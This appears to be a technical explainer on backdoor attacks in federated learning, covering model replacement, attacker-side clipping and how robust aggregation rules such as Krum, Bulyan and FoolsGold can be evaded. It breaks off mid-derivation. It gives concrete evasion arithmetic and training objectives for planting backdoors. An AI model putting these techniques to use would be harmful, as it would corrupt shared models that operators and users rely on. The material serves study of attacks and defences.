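# Distributed backdoor attacks on federated learning that clip parameters to pass robust aggregation

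## Federated learning, backdoors and two kinds of clipping

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Each client trains a copy of a central server's model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which the server combines. Google proposed the method in 2017. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to improve next-word prediction, and Apple uses it to personalise its voice assistant Siri (Lachnit and Karame, 2025, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*).

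The server never sees the clients' data and cannot check how a client produced its change. A malicious client can therefore train a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, into its copy of the model and submit the result. Servers can respond with Byzantine-robust aggregation, which combines the clients' contributions by a rule meant to tolerate a limited number of arbitrary or malicious ones, often by discarding those far from the rest. Clipping attacks get around such rules by having several malicious clients keep their submissions within the range that honest clients produce, leaving no outliers to discard.

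### One training round

These attacks target horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold different examples with the same features and share one model architecture. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different features of the same examples, as a bank and an insurer might for the same customers (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023, *BadVFL*).

A horizontal round $t$ starts when the server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ trains that model for a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples, using settings such as the learning rate and batch size that the server chose beforehand. It ends up with a local model $w_t^k$ and returns the difference, $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$. This difference is the client's update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients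 with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves along the average of the clients' updates. With $\eta = 1$ and equal amounts of data on each client, the new global model is the mean of the models the clients trained. This rule is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg.

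Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that a realistic mobile deployment has ten million or more clients, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Experiments typically use only tens or hundreds of clients.

Clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that they come from different distributions, since people differ in how they write or type. Honest clients' updates therefore differ too. The benign range is the spread of values across honest clients' models or updates in a round. The wider this range is, the easier it is for an attacker to hide.

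### Backdoors and their two measures

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Often those inputs carry a trigger, a pattern added to activate the backdoor, such as a white square in the corner of an image. Other backdoors need no added pattern. For example, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice.

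The attacker has two aims, and each has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, write the latter as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

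where $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is an input with the trigger applied, $y$ is its true class and $y^*$ is the target.

The condition $y \neq y^*$ matters because without it a failed attack can still score above zero. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a baseline attack failed completely but scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds. Lachnit and Karame's formula for "backdoor accuracy" does not itself exclude such inputs, so a reader comparing figures across papers has to check which inputs each figure includes.

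An attacker who ruins clean accuracy gains nothing, because the operator would notice the damage and not deploy the model, as Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil*. Honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor once the malicious clients stop taking part, so some papers report how many rounds the backdoor survives after the attack ends.

### What the attacker controls

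Bagdasaryan and colleagues defined a threat model that later work has largely kept. The attacker fully controls one or more clients, for instance phones infected with malware. The attacker can choose these clients' training data, train with any procedure and settings, edit the parameters before submitting them, and change all of this from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients. Someone who can only poison a dataset has much less power, because the client still follows the prescribed training procedure.

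Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In *Poisoning with Cerberus*, Lyu, Han and colleagues assume an adversary who does not know the aggregation rule. Sun and colleagues assume one who knows the exact limit that the server places on updates. Fenaux and colleagues assume one who knows the rule, its settings and every honest update of the round before submitting anything. A defence that works against the first adversary may fail against the last, so a claim of robustness should state what the attacker is assumed to know.

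Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by letting the server learn the combined update without seeing individual ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that this rules out anomaly detection altogether. Defences that compare individual updates require the server to see them.

### Model replacement

Suppose that 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, one of them is malicious, and the server learning rate is 1. The attacker trains a backdoored model $w^*$ and submits the unscaled difference $w^* - w_t$. The server averages this with 29 honest updates trained without the backdoor, which shrinks the attacker's update by a factor of 30. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution and that the global model quickly loses the rest.

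The remedy is to multiply first. If the attacker submits $30(w^* - w_t)$, the averaging step becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{30}\Big[30(w^* - w_t) + \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k\Big] = w^* + \frac{1}{30}\sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k$$

The old global model drops out. What remains is the attacker's model plus a leftover from the honest clients, and near convergence that leftover is small, because honest updates are then short or point in different directions and cancel. The attacker has replaced the global model in one round. In general the multiplier, or boost factor, for malicious client 1 is

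$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_1}$$

which gives 30 in this example, the set-up that Sun and colleagues used.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced the attack, report a scaling factor of 100 for an experiment with 10 clients per round. The factor has to cancel the server's divisor, and their server divides the sum of updates by the total number of clients, 100, rather than by the 10 it selected. An attacker who does not know the divisor can raise the factor each round and watch how well the backdoor works. Even a factor too small to cancel the divisor can produce a usable backdoor.

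Against undefended averaging, a single malicious client using the method in a single round immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the main task. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 malicious clients achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while poisoning the data alone required 400 malicious clients. A year later, however, Sun and colleagues found that on handwritten digits the attack weakened once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Their honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, unlike those in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main image experiments.

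Model replacement multiplies the attacker's update, which makes it easy to detect for a server that measures the length of updates. Length here means the Euclidean norm $\|\Delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. Multiplying an update by 30 also multiplies its length by 30. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, but an attacker whose backdoored model was at a distance of 1 from the global model would have to submit an update of length 30. To stay within length 2 after boosting, the attacker's model may differ from the global one by no more than $2/30$, or about 0.07.

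Fenaux and colleagues base a theory of backdoors on the distance between malicious and honest updates. An outlier detector catches malicious updates more easily the further they lie from honest ones. Where a rule caps the influence of each update, exceeding the cap gives the attacker no further benefit.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They argued that a server training on diverse clients has to tolerate unusual models, and proposed scaling the malicious update only up to the bound that a detector permits. The smaller update can pass the detector but does not fully replace the global model.

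This trade-off is less severe when several attackers take part in the same round. Sun and colleagues have them divide the boosted update evenly. With five malicious clients among the 30, each multiplies its update by 6 instead of 30, and their combined contribution to the average stays the same.

### Who clips, and what they limit

"Clipping" names both an attack technique and a defence. In attacker-side clipping, malicious clients limit their own parameters or update to a range estimated from honest clients, in order to pass inspection. In server-side clipping, the server scales down any update longer than a set limit, whoever sent it. If the limit is $M$, the server replaces each update by

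$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|_2 / M)}$$

The server leaves an update shorter than $M$ unchanged and scales a longer one down to length $M$. With $M = 3$, an update of length 30 shrinks to a tenth of its size and keeps its direction. After averaging over 30 clients, it can move the global model by at most 0.1. The server could instead discard updates longer than $M$. Sun and colleagues treat clipping and discarding as equivalent against an attacker who knows $M$, since that attacker will never exceed it. Their norm-bounded attack stays within $M$ by training the backdoor under a length constraint.

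The other difference lies in what the clipping limits. The formula above limits the length of the whole update. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, have the attacker clamp each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across clients, trains a backdoored model with value $v_j$ there, and submits

$$\max\big(\mu_j - z\sigma_j,\ \min(v_j,\ \mu_j + z\sigma_j)\big)$$

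so that a value outside the interval moves to its nearest edge. The number $z$ sets the width. Baruch and colleagues clamp the parameters themselves and not the update, but this changes nothing of substance: every client started from the same $w_t$, and subtracting it shifts the interval without widening it.

An update can pass a per-parameter check and fail a length check, or the reverse. In a model with a million parameters, about the size of the larger network that Baruch and colleagues attacked, moving every parameter by 0.002 produces an update of length $0.002 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 2$, though each single shift may be unremarkable. Conversely, a length limit of 2 lets one parameter move by 2 if nothing else moves, though possibly no honest client has ever submitted such a value.

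### Two meanings of "distributed"

A backdoor attack can be called distributed simply because several malicious clients coordinate. They may all train on the same complete trigger and coordinate only what they submit, as with the five attackers who share one boosted update.

"Distributed backdoor attack" can also mean that the attackers split the trigger itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced this version in *DBA*. Each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the finished model responds to the whole trigger.

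Malicious clients can coordinate without splitting a trigger, and Lian and colleagues distinguish coordination from trigger splitting. Of the nineteen studies of distributed backdoors they examined, fourteen evaluate a split trigger and five coordinate clients without an established one. One of the five adjusts the malicious updates so that each becomes shorter while their sum stays the same, which resembles attacker-side clipping and needs no split trigger.

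Two 2023 papers, one by Lyu and colleagues and one by Naseri and colleagues, use "distributed" in the broad sense when they describe the origins of clipping attacks. In their accounts of related work, both group *A Little Is Enough* with *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* as attacks that evade Byzantine-robust rules by clipping malicious parameters to the range of honest ones. Their agreement provides weaker support than two independent accounts would, because Yufei Han is an author of both papers and the two passages are nearly identical in wording.

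The description fits *A Little Is Enough* well, except for the setting. Baruch and colleagues studied distributed training in which workers receive chunks of one dataset, so their data are identically distributed, and explicitly distinguished this setting from federated learning.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) fits this description only loosely. Its attack limits the length of the whole update, not the size of individual parameters. The limit is the server's own clipping threshold, which Sun and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker to make the test harder. Most of their analysis concerns a single malicious client per round. The paper mainly studies defences. Its central finding, from one dataset of handwritten digits, was that server-side clipping with a little added noise reduced the effect of the attacks they tried without much loss of accuracy on clean data.

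## Working out what an aggregation rule accepts

Server-side clipping handles each update separately, but most Byzantine-robust rules compare the updates in a round with one another, so which updates they accept depends on what the honest clients sent. Below, a round has $n$ clients, of which $f$ are malicious, and $x_i$ is the update from client $i$.

Suppose seven clients each submit a value for one parameter, or coordinate. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0. Two are malicious and want to push the value up. If both send 10, the mean of all seven is 3.57. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the rule is any fixed weighted sum, such as the mean, one malicious client who knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector. A robust rule therefore has to treat a submission differently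 depending on its value.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values of each coordinate and takes the middle one. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i \in U_j} x_{i,j}$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s value in coordinate $j$, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values survive the trimming in that coordinate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both require fewer than half of the clients to be attackers. The trimmed mean also requires $b \ge f$, so the server has to guess an upper limit on the number of attackers. Baruch and colleagues point out that "trimmed mean" also refers to variants that keep the $n-f$ or $n-2f$ values nearest the median, so readers have to check which one a paper used.

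With $b=2$ and both attackers at 10, the values 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 remain after trimming, so the trimmed mean is 1.1. The median is also 1.1. If both attackers instead send 1.2, the highest honest value, the trimmed mean and the median stay at 1.1, while the plain mean drops to 1.06, which is closer to the honest mean. Both robust rules limit the shift from the honest mean to 0.1 here, but attackers can cause all of that shift without leaving the honest range.

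Neither rule rejects a client outright, since every submission affects the sorting. With $b=f$, the attackers can place the trimmed mean anywhere between the average of the $n-2f$ lowest honest values and the average of the $n-2f$ highest. In this example, that range is 0.9 to 1.1. They can do this in every coordinate at once, with a different target in each.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the worst-case errors of aggregation rules, assuming only that the covariance of honest updates is bounded. For the median and the trimmed mean, small errors across many coordinates add up, so the worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The best estimators avoid this factor, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

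### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's entire update and ignores the others. A simpler idea would be to select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the rest, but two attackers can defeat that. One sends a remote vector that drags the centre of the group away, and the other submits exactly that centre. Krum avoids this by counting only the nearest neighbours. Each update gets the score

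$$s(i) = \sum_{k \in N_i} \|x_i - x_k\|_2^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$, and the lowest score wins. The proof requires $2f+2<n$. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and that their spread is small compared with the length of the true gradient, the vector that they all estimate. Baruch and colleagues quote a looser limit, any number below half, which the original proof does not cover.

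In the example, each score sums three squared distances. If both attackers send 10, Krum picks one of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which tie with a score of 0.06. If both send 1.2, each attacker is at distance zero from the other attacker and from the honest client at 1.2. Its third neighbour is at 1.1, so its score is 0.01. No client at another value scores below 0.03, so Krum outputs 1.2, which is twice as far from the honest mean as the trimmed mean was. Krum favours updates that are close to their neighbours, and colluding clients can make their updates as close to each other as they like.

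Krum can even select a malicious update slightly outside the honest range. If one attacker sends 1.22 and the other sends 1.35, Krum selects 1.22, whose score of 0.0317 is lower than the 0.0329 of the honest client at 1.2. Blanchard and colleagues' proof allows Krum to select a malicious update, but bounds that update's distance from the true gradient using distances between honest updates.

Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, often with $m=n-f$. The 2017 proof covered a slower version that runs Krum repeatedly, and it applies only when $n-m>2f+2$, which $m=n-f$ never satisfies. With $m=5$ in the example, attackers who send 10 have no effect, and the output is exactly 1.0. When they send 1.2, Multi-Krum keeps both of them and discards the honest client at 0.8 and either the one at 0.9 or the one at 1.0, whose scores tie. The output is then 1.14 or 1.12, respectively.

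### Bulyan and the geometric median

Krum measures distance over the whole update, so an attacker can change one parameter of a large model a great deal without adding much to that distance. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to prevent this. The server first runs another rule, usually Krum, repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has $n-2f$ of them. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $n-4f$ values nearest the median of that selection. Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be attackers. With two attackers, it needs at least eleven clients. With exactly eleven, the server selects seven updates in the first step and averages three values per coordinate in the second.

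Under Bulyan, an update can directly influence a coordinate only if the whole update is close to others and its value in that coordinate is close to the median. A model clamped to the benign range can meet both conditions, and Baruch and colleagues got the same malicious parameters past the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. If the seven updates left after Bulyan's first step had the values in the example, with both attackers at 1.2, the output would be between 1.1 and 1.17, depending on how the server breaks ties.

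The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - v\|_2$$

The rule is robust because the distances are not squared. At the minimum, unless it coincides with an update, the unit vectors from $v$ to the updates sum to zero, so each client pulls with equal strength however far away its update is. An attacker therefore does as well with a moderate update as with a huge one. The rule needs an honest majority, $n \ge 2f+1$, and the more tightly the honest updates cluster, the less the attackers can displace the result. With a single coordinate, it equals the ordinary median. Federated-learning papers often test it under the name RFA, for robust federated aggregation.

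| Rule | Condition on attackers | Output if both send 10 | Output if both send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | None tolerated | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Median | $f < n/2$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, $b=2$ | $f \le b < n/2$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | $n \ge 2f+1$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | $2f+2 < n$ | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=5$ | $f < n/2$ | 1.0 | 1.12 or 1.14 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | Too few clients | Too few clients |

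### What the guarantees promise

Yin and colleagues assume that every honest client holds $s$ examples drawn independently from one distribution. They consider first a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Training with the trimmed mean then ends at a distance from that minimum of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on the number of parameters. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is the attackers' contribution, their share of the clients multiplied by the noise in one honest client's update. For the median there is a further term of order $1/s$. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the two terms above, so some room for attackers remains whichever rule the server picks.

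Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, and for them the promise is weaker: training reaches a point where the average loss is nearly flat. Blanchard and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Krum. Training ends up where the gradient is no longer than $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient, and

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

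For seven clients and two attackers, $\eta$ is about 7.3. The honest values in the example have a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives a threshold of about 1.04. If the true gradient is 1.0, it falls below the threshold, so the guarantee no longer ensures progress. Blanchard and colleagues note that malicious clients in such regions can exploit the noise to bias what the server selects.

These theorems concern the average loss on ordinary data, which a backdoor barely affects. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary inputs activates the backdoor and the loss on each of them rises by $L$, the average loss rises by $pL$. If green cars make up one in 10,000 test images, mislabelling all of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary data need not raise the average loss at all. A model can therefore satisfy a convergence theorem and still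 have an attack success rate of 100%.

In an early experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 40 machines, 5% of which had swapped labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. This is good evidence that the two rules protect the main task from crude sabotage, but measuring accuracy on ordinary digits cannot detect a backdoor. A year later, Baruch and colleagues controlled 20% of the workers and planted backdoors in classifiers for digits and small colour photographs without hurting accuracy.

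### Why non-IID data widens the accepted set

Under these rules, attackers can shift the aggregate further when the honest updates are more spread out. If the spread in the example doubles, the honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Two attackers sending 1.4 then move the trimmed mean to 1.2, an error of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

When honest clients disagree about the sign of a change, a minority of attackers can reverse it. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction although most clients are honest. Any two attacker values below −0.1 would have the same effect.

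With identically distributed data, a server can narrow the spread of honest updates by having each client use more examples per update. Blanchard and colleagues note that averaging over a batch divides the noise by the square root of the batch size. This helps less with non-IID data, because clients' honest updates differ no matter how many examples each one uses. Baruch and colleagues observe that the existing defences all assumed identically distributed data.

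Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put a number on the link between honest spread and error. For an aggregation rule $F$ they define the robustness coefficient

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|_2^2}$$

The supremum runs over all updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients that could be honest, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of their updates. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and the denominator is the squared spread of the honest updates. The error is therefore at most $\sqrt{\kappa^*}$ times the honest spread, so doubling the spread doubles this bound.

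For 100 clients with 10 attackers, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas give a coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m=90$. The earlier bound for Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), $6(1+f/(n-2f))$, gives 6.75. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.125. The largest shift attackers can cause in Multi-Krum's output is therefore between 0.7 and 1.6 times the honest spread. Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum, though *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a slightly modified version.

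The lower bound for Multi-Krum comes from an arrangement that non-IID data could plausibly produce. In this arrangement, 80 honest clients send 0, 10 unusual honest clients send −1, and 10 attackers send a value just below 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to the majority than the unusual clients' values, so Multi-Krum keeps all the attackers and discards the 10 unusual clients. The output is +0.11, while the mean of all the honest clients' values is −0.11.

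Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, had seen the same thing happen in training. They gave each of ten honest clients the images of a single digit and added malicious clients who labelled 1s as 7s. Multi-Krum performed especially badly, even though they gave it the true number of attackers. The malicious updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, so the rule removed honest clients. One digit per client is an extreme split, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often milder differences would cause it.

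### FoolsGold and the penalty for similarity

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, treats close agreement between clients as a sign of sybils, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker. The reasoning is that sybils share an objective and so push the model in similar directions, while honest clients with different data do not.

The server adds up each client's updates over past rounds into a history $H_i$ and computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

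$$c_{ik} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_k}{\|H_i\|_2\,\|H_k\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity of two histories is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A correction called pardoning then lowers an honest client's similarity to a sybil if that sybil resembles some other client more. Client $i$'s provisional weight is $1-\max_k c_{ik}$, where $c_{ik}$ is its corrected similarity to client $k$, and the server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. A final step pushes the weights towards 0 and 1. At the default setting, a rescaled weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

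Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and the most distinctive honest client's similarity never exceeds 0.2. The provisional weights are 0.05 for each sybil and 0.8 for the honest client, which rescale to 0.06 and 1. The server then gives the sybils no weight and that honest client full weight.

FoolsGold does not need a limit on the number of attackers. In Fung and colleagues' tests, it stopped 990 sybils in a system with 10 honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble, so they recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum to handle that case. It also requires at least one honest client with data for each class. On a network-intrusion dataset, it once penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker.

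Attacker-side clipping alone does not help against this defence, because shortening an update leaves its direction unchanged, and attackers who all submit the same clamped model have a similarity of 1. The attackers have to make their submissions differ. Fung and colleagues describe how two sybils could do this by having one add a random vector $\zeta$ to its update and the other subtract it, which lowers their similarity without changing the sum of the two updates.

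Baruch and colleagues argue that FoolsGold relies heavily on honest clients having different (non-IID) data. But when Fung and colleagues tested five sybils against ten honest clients on digits and faces, the attack rate stayed below 1% whether each client held a single class or a uniform mix, and at the settings in between. Those sybils all flipped the same label and made no effort to look different from one another, which is the easiest case for the defence.

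It is hard to use at scale. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points to the memory needed to store the clients' models and to the number of comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of clients. A round with 1,000 clients has 499,500 pairs to compare. In a deployment with millions of phones, most would also take part too rarely for the server to build a useful history of them.

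Researchers have nonetheless tested FoolsGold against distributed backdoors more often than the other rules. Of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues tabulate, six tested FoolsGold, five Krum or Multi-Krum, four the geometric median or RFA, and one the trimmed mean. None is listed as testing the coordinate-wise median or Bulyan, although one study used fifteen defences that the table does not list individually.

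## Computing the room left by per-parameter clipping

An attacker whose values stay within the honest range keeps some influence under every aggregation rule that compares values or distances. Whether that influence is enough to plant a backdoor depends on how far a malicious value can be from the honest mean and how much of the shift survives aggregation. In the first version of *A Little Is Enough* (February 2019), Baruch and colleagues measure the distance from the mean in standard deviations. A malicious value may lie up to $z\sigma_j$ from the mean $\mu_j$ of parameter $j$, and the attack depends on the choice of $z$.

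### Estimating the range without seeing honest models

The attacker needs $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for every parameter but may have no access to the honest workers' models. Baruch and colleagues therefore have each corrupted worker first train honestly on its own chunk of the data. The attacker then computes each parameter's mean and standard deviation across these models. Since all chunks come from one distribution, these models are a random sample of the models all workers would produce by training honestly.

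An attacker with few corrupted workers has a small sample and can estimate the mean only roughly. The mean of 12 independent values has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or $0.29\sigma$. In the backdoor experiments, the attacker had 12 workers and kept within $0.2\sigma$ of its estimated mean, so the centre of its interval would typically be off by more than the interval's half-width. This error is random and changes from round to round, so unlike a backdoor, it does not push the model in a consistent direction.

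A reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' NeurIPS submission asked whether the 12 corrupted workers in the experiments could see the honest workers' data, since the evaluation did not say. If they could, the reviewer noted, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without seeing that data. The reviewer also asked how many workers make up a "representative portion", the paper's condition for estimating the range from corrupted workers alone.

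### Deriving z

Suppose that 24 of 50 workers are corrupted and all send the same value $v$, somewhere above the mean. If at least two honest workers happen to have values above $v$, then 26 of the 50 values are $v$ or higher and 24 are lower, so the median is $v$. In general, with $n$ workers of whom $f$ are corrupted, the attacker needs

$$h = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

honest values beyond its own. The further out $v$ lies, the fewer honest values lie beyond it. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the share of them below $\mu + z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)$, the standard normal cumulative function, and the attacker wants the largest $z$ that still leaves $h$ honest values above.

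The first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper takes the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-h)/n$. In the example, the right-hand side is $48/50 = 0.96$, and a table of the normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$. This calculation treats all 50 values as draws from the honest distribution, though only 26 of them are. Two of those 26 must lie above $v$, so the correct share is $24/26 = 0.923$, which gives $z = 1.43$. The formula had apparently changed by the time of the NeurIPS submission. A reviewer tidying the notation wrote the condition with $(n-f-h)/(n-f)$, which counts only honest workers.

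Baruch and colleagues expect enough honest values beyond $v$ "with high probability", which is too optimistic under either count. The chance that at least two of 26 honest values lie beyond $v$ is about 28% at $z = 1.75$ and about 60% at $z = 1.43$. But the attacker loses little when too few do, because the median then lands at or near the highest honest values below $v$.

The experiments used 51 workers with 12 corrupted, the largest number that Bulyan's condition $n \ge 4f+3$ allows. With so many more honest workers to win over, $z$ is much smaller:

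| Corrupted workers | Honest values needed | $z$, counting all workers | $z$, counting honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 12 of 51 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 12 of 27 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

The last row describes the second stage of Bulyan in these experiments. If the 27 models selected in the first stage include all 12 malicious ones, the attackers' share rises from 24% to 44%, which widens the interval. A rule that discards honest workers in its first stage can therefore leave the attacker more room in its second.

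For backdoors, Baruch and colleagues used $z = 0.2$, well below the limit for both worker counts. To stop the model from learning at all, they used values up to 1.5. They justify 1.5 as leaving a margin below 1.75, but 1.75 is the limit for the example with 24 corrupted workers of 50. With 12 of 51, 1.5 is far outside the range in which the attacker can expect to set the median. The attack at 1.5 still damaged training under every rule they tested, so the attack can work even when $z$ exceeds the derived limit.

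The honest count has a second use for someone judging a defence. It is also roughly the furthest that corrupted workers can move the median by any means. If all 12 sent enormous values, the median would still fall on an honest value about $0.4\sigma$ above the mean. As the number of workers grows while the attackers' share $q = f/n$ stays fixed, both quantities approach

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\right)$$

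which is 0.97 for a share of 40%, 0.32 for 20%, 0.14 for 10% and 0.013 for 1%. The number of workers drops out, so recruiting more of them does not shrink the interval unless the attackers' share falls. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) draws a similar lesson for robust rules in general. It requires of a robust rule that its expected squared error stay below a constant times $\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of malicious workers and $\rho^2$ measures how much honest vectors differ. This bound remains positive even with infinitely many workers.

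### Fitting a backdoor into the range

An interval this narrow is useful only if some model inside it contains the backdoor. The attacker searches for one by starting from the estimated mean model and training it on

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_\Delta$$

where $\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the attacker's inputs with the attacker's labels, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The other term penalises movement away from the original parameters:

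$$\ell_\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \frac{v_j - v_j^{\text{old}}}{\max(z\sigma_j,\ 10^{-5})} \right)^2$$

Dividing by $z\sigma_j$ measures each parameter's change relative to the change it is allowed. A change of half the allowed size gives a penalty of 0.25, one of the full size gives 1, and one three times that size gives 9. Training therefore tends to spread the backdoor over many parameters and to make larger changes where the values in honest models differ more. An ordinary distance penalty would be the same for a change of 0.01 whether honest workers' values for that parameter were identical or varied widely. The floor of $10^{-5}$ only prevents division by tiny numbers.

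The penalty discourages large changes but does not prevent them, so the attacker finishes by clamping every parameter to the range $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$, using the earlier formula for attacker-side clipping. All corrupted workers then submit the same clamped model. Training with the penalty first makes the clamp less destructive, because a model trained without it might rely on a few large changes, and clamping those could remove the backdoor.

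Choosing $\alpha$ involves a similar balance. With a high $\alpha$, the model learns the backdoor quickly but its parameters move further from their original values, so Baruch and colleagues recommend the smallest value that still works. They used 0.2 in the main backdoor experiments.

### Why Krum selects the clipped model

Krum compares whole parameter vectors, so the derivation of $z$, which treats each parameter separately, does not apply to it directly. Baruch and colleagues observed that the model built to evade the trimmed mean also evaded Krum. They attributed this to the high dimension of the parameter space, where even the best honest worker has some parameters far from the mean.

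Let $V = \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ be the total variance of an honest model, summed over all parameters. The expected squared distance between an honest model and the mean is $V$. Between two honest models it is $2V$, because their noise is independent. The clipped model is at most $z\sigma_j$ from the mean in every parameter, so its squared distance from the mean is at most $z^2V$, and its expected squared distance from an honest model is at most $(1+z^2)V$. With $z = 0.2$, these bounds are $0.04V$ and $1.04V$.

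With 51 workers and 12 attackers, Krum adds up the squared distances to the 37 nearest neighbours. A malicious model has 11 exact copies of itself at distance zero and needs 26 honest neighbours. An honest model has the 12 malicious ones as its nearest neighbours and needs 25 honest ones besides. Their scores are

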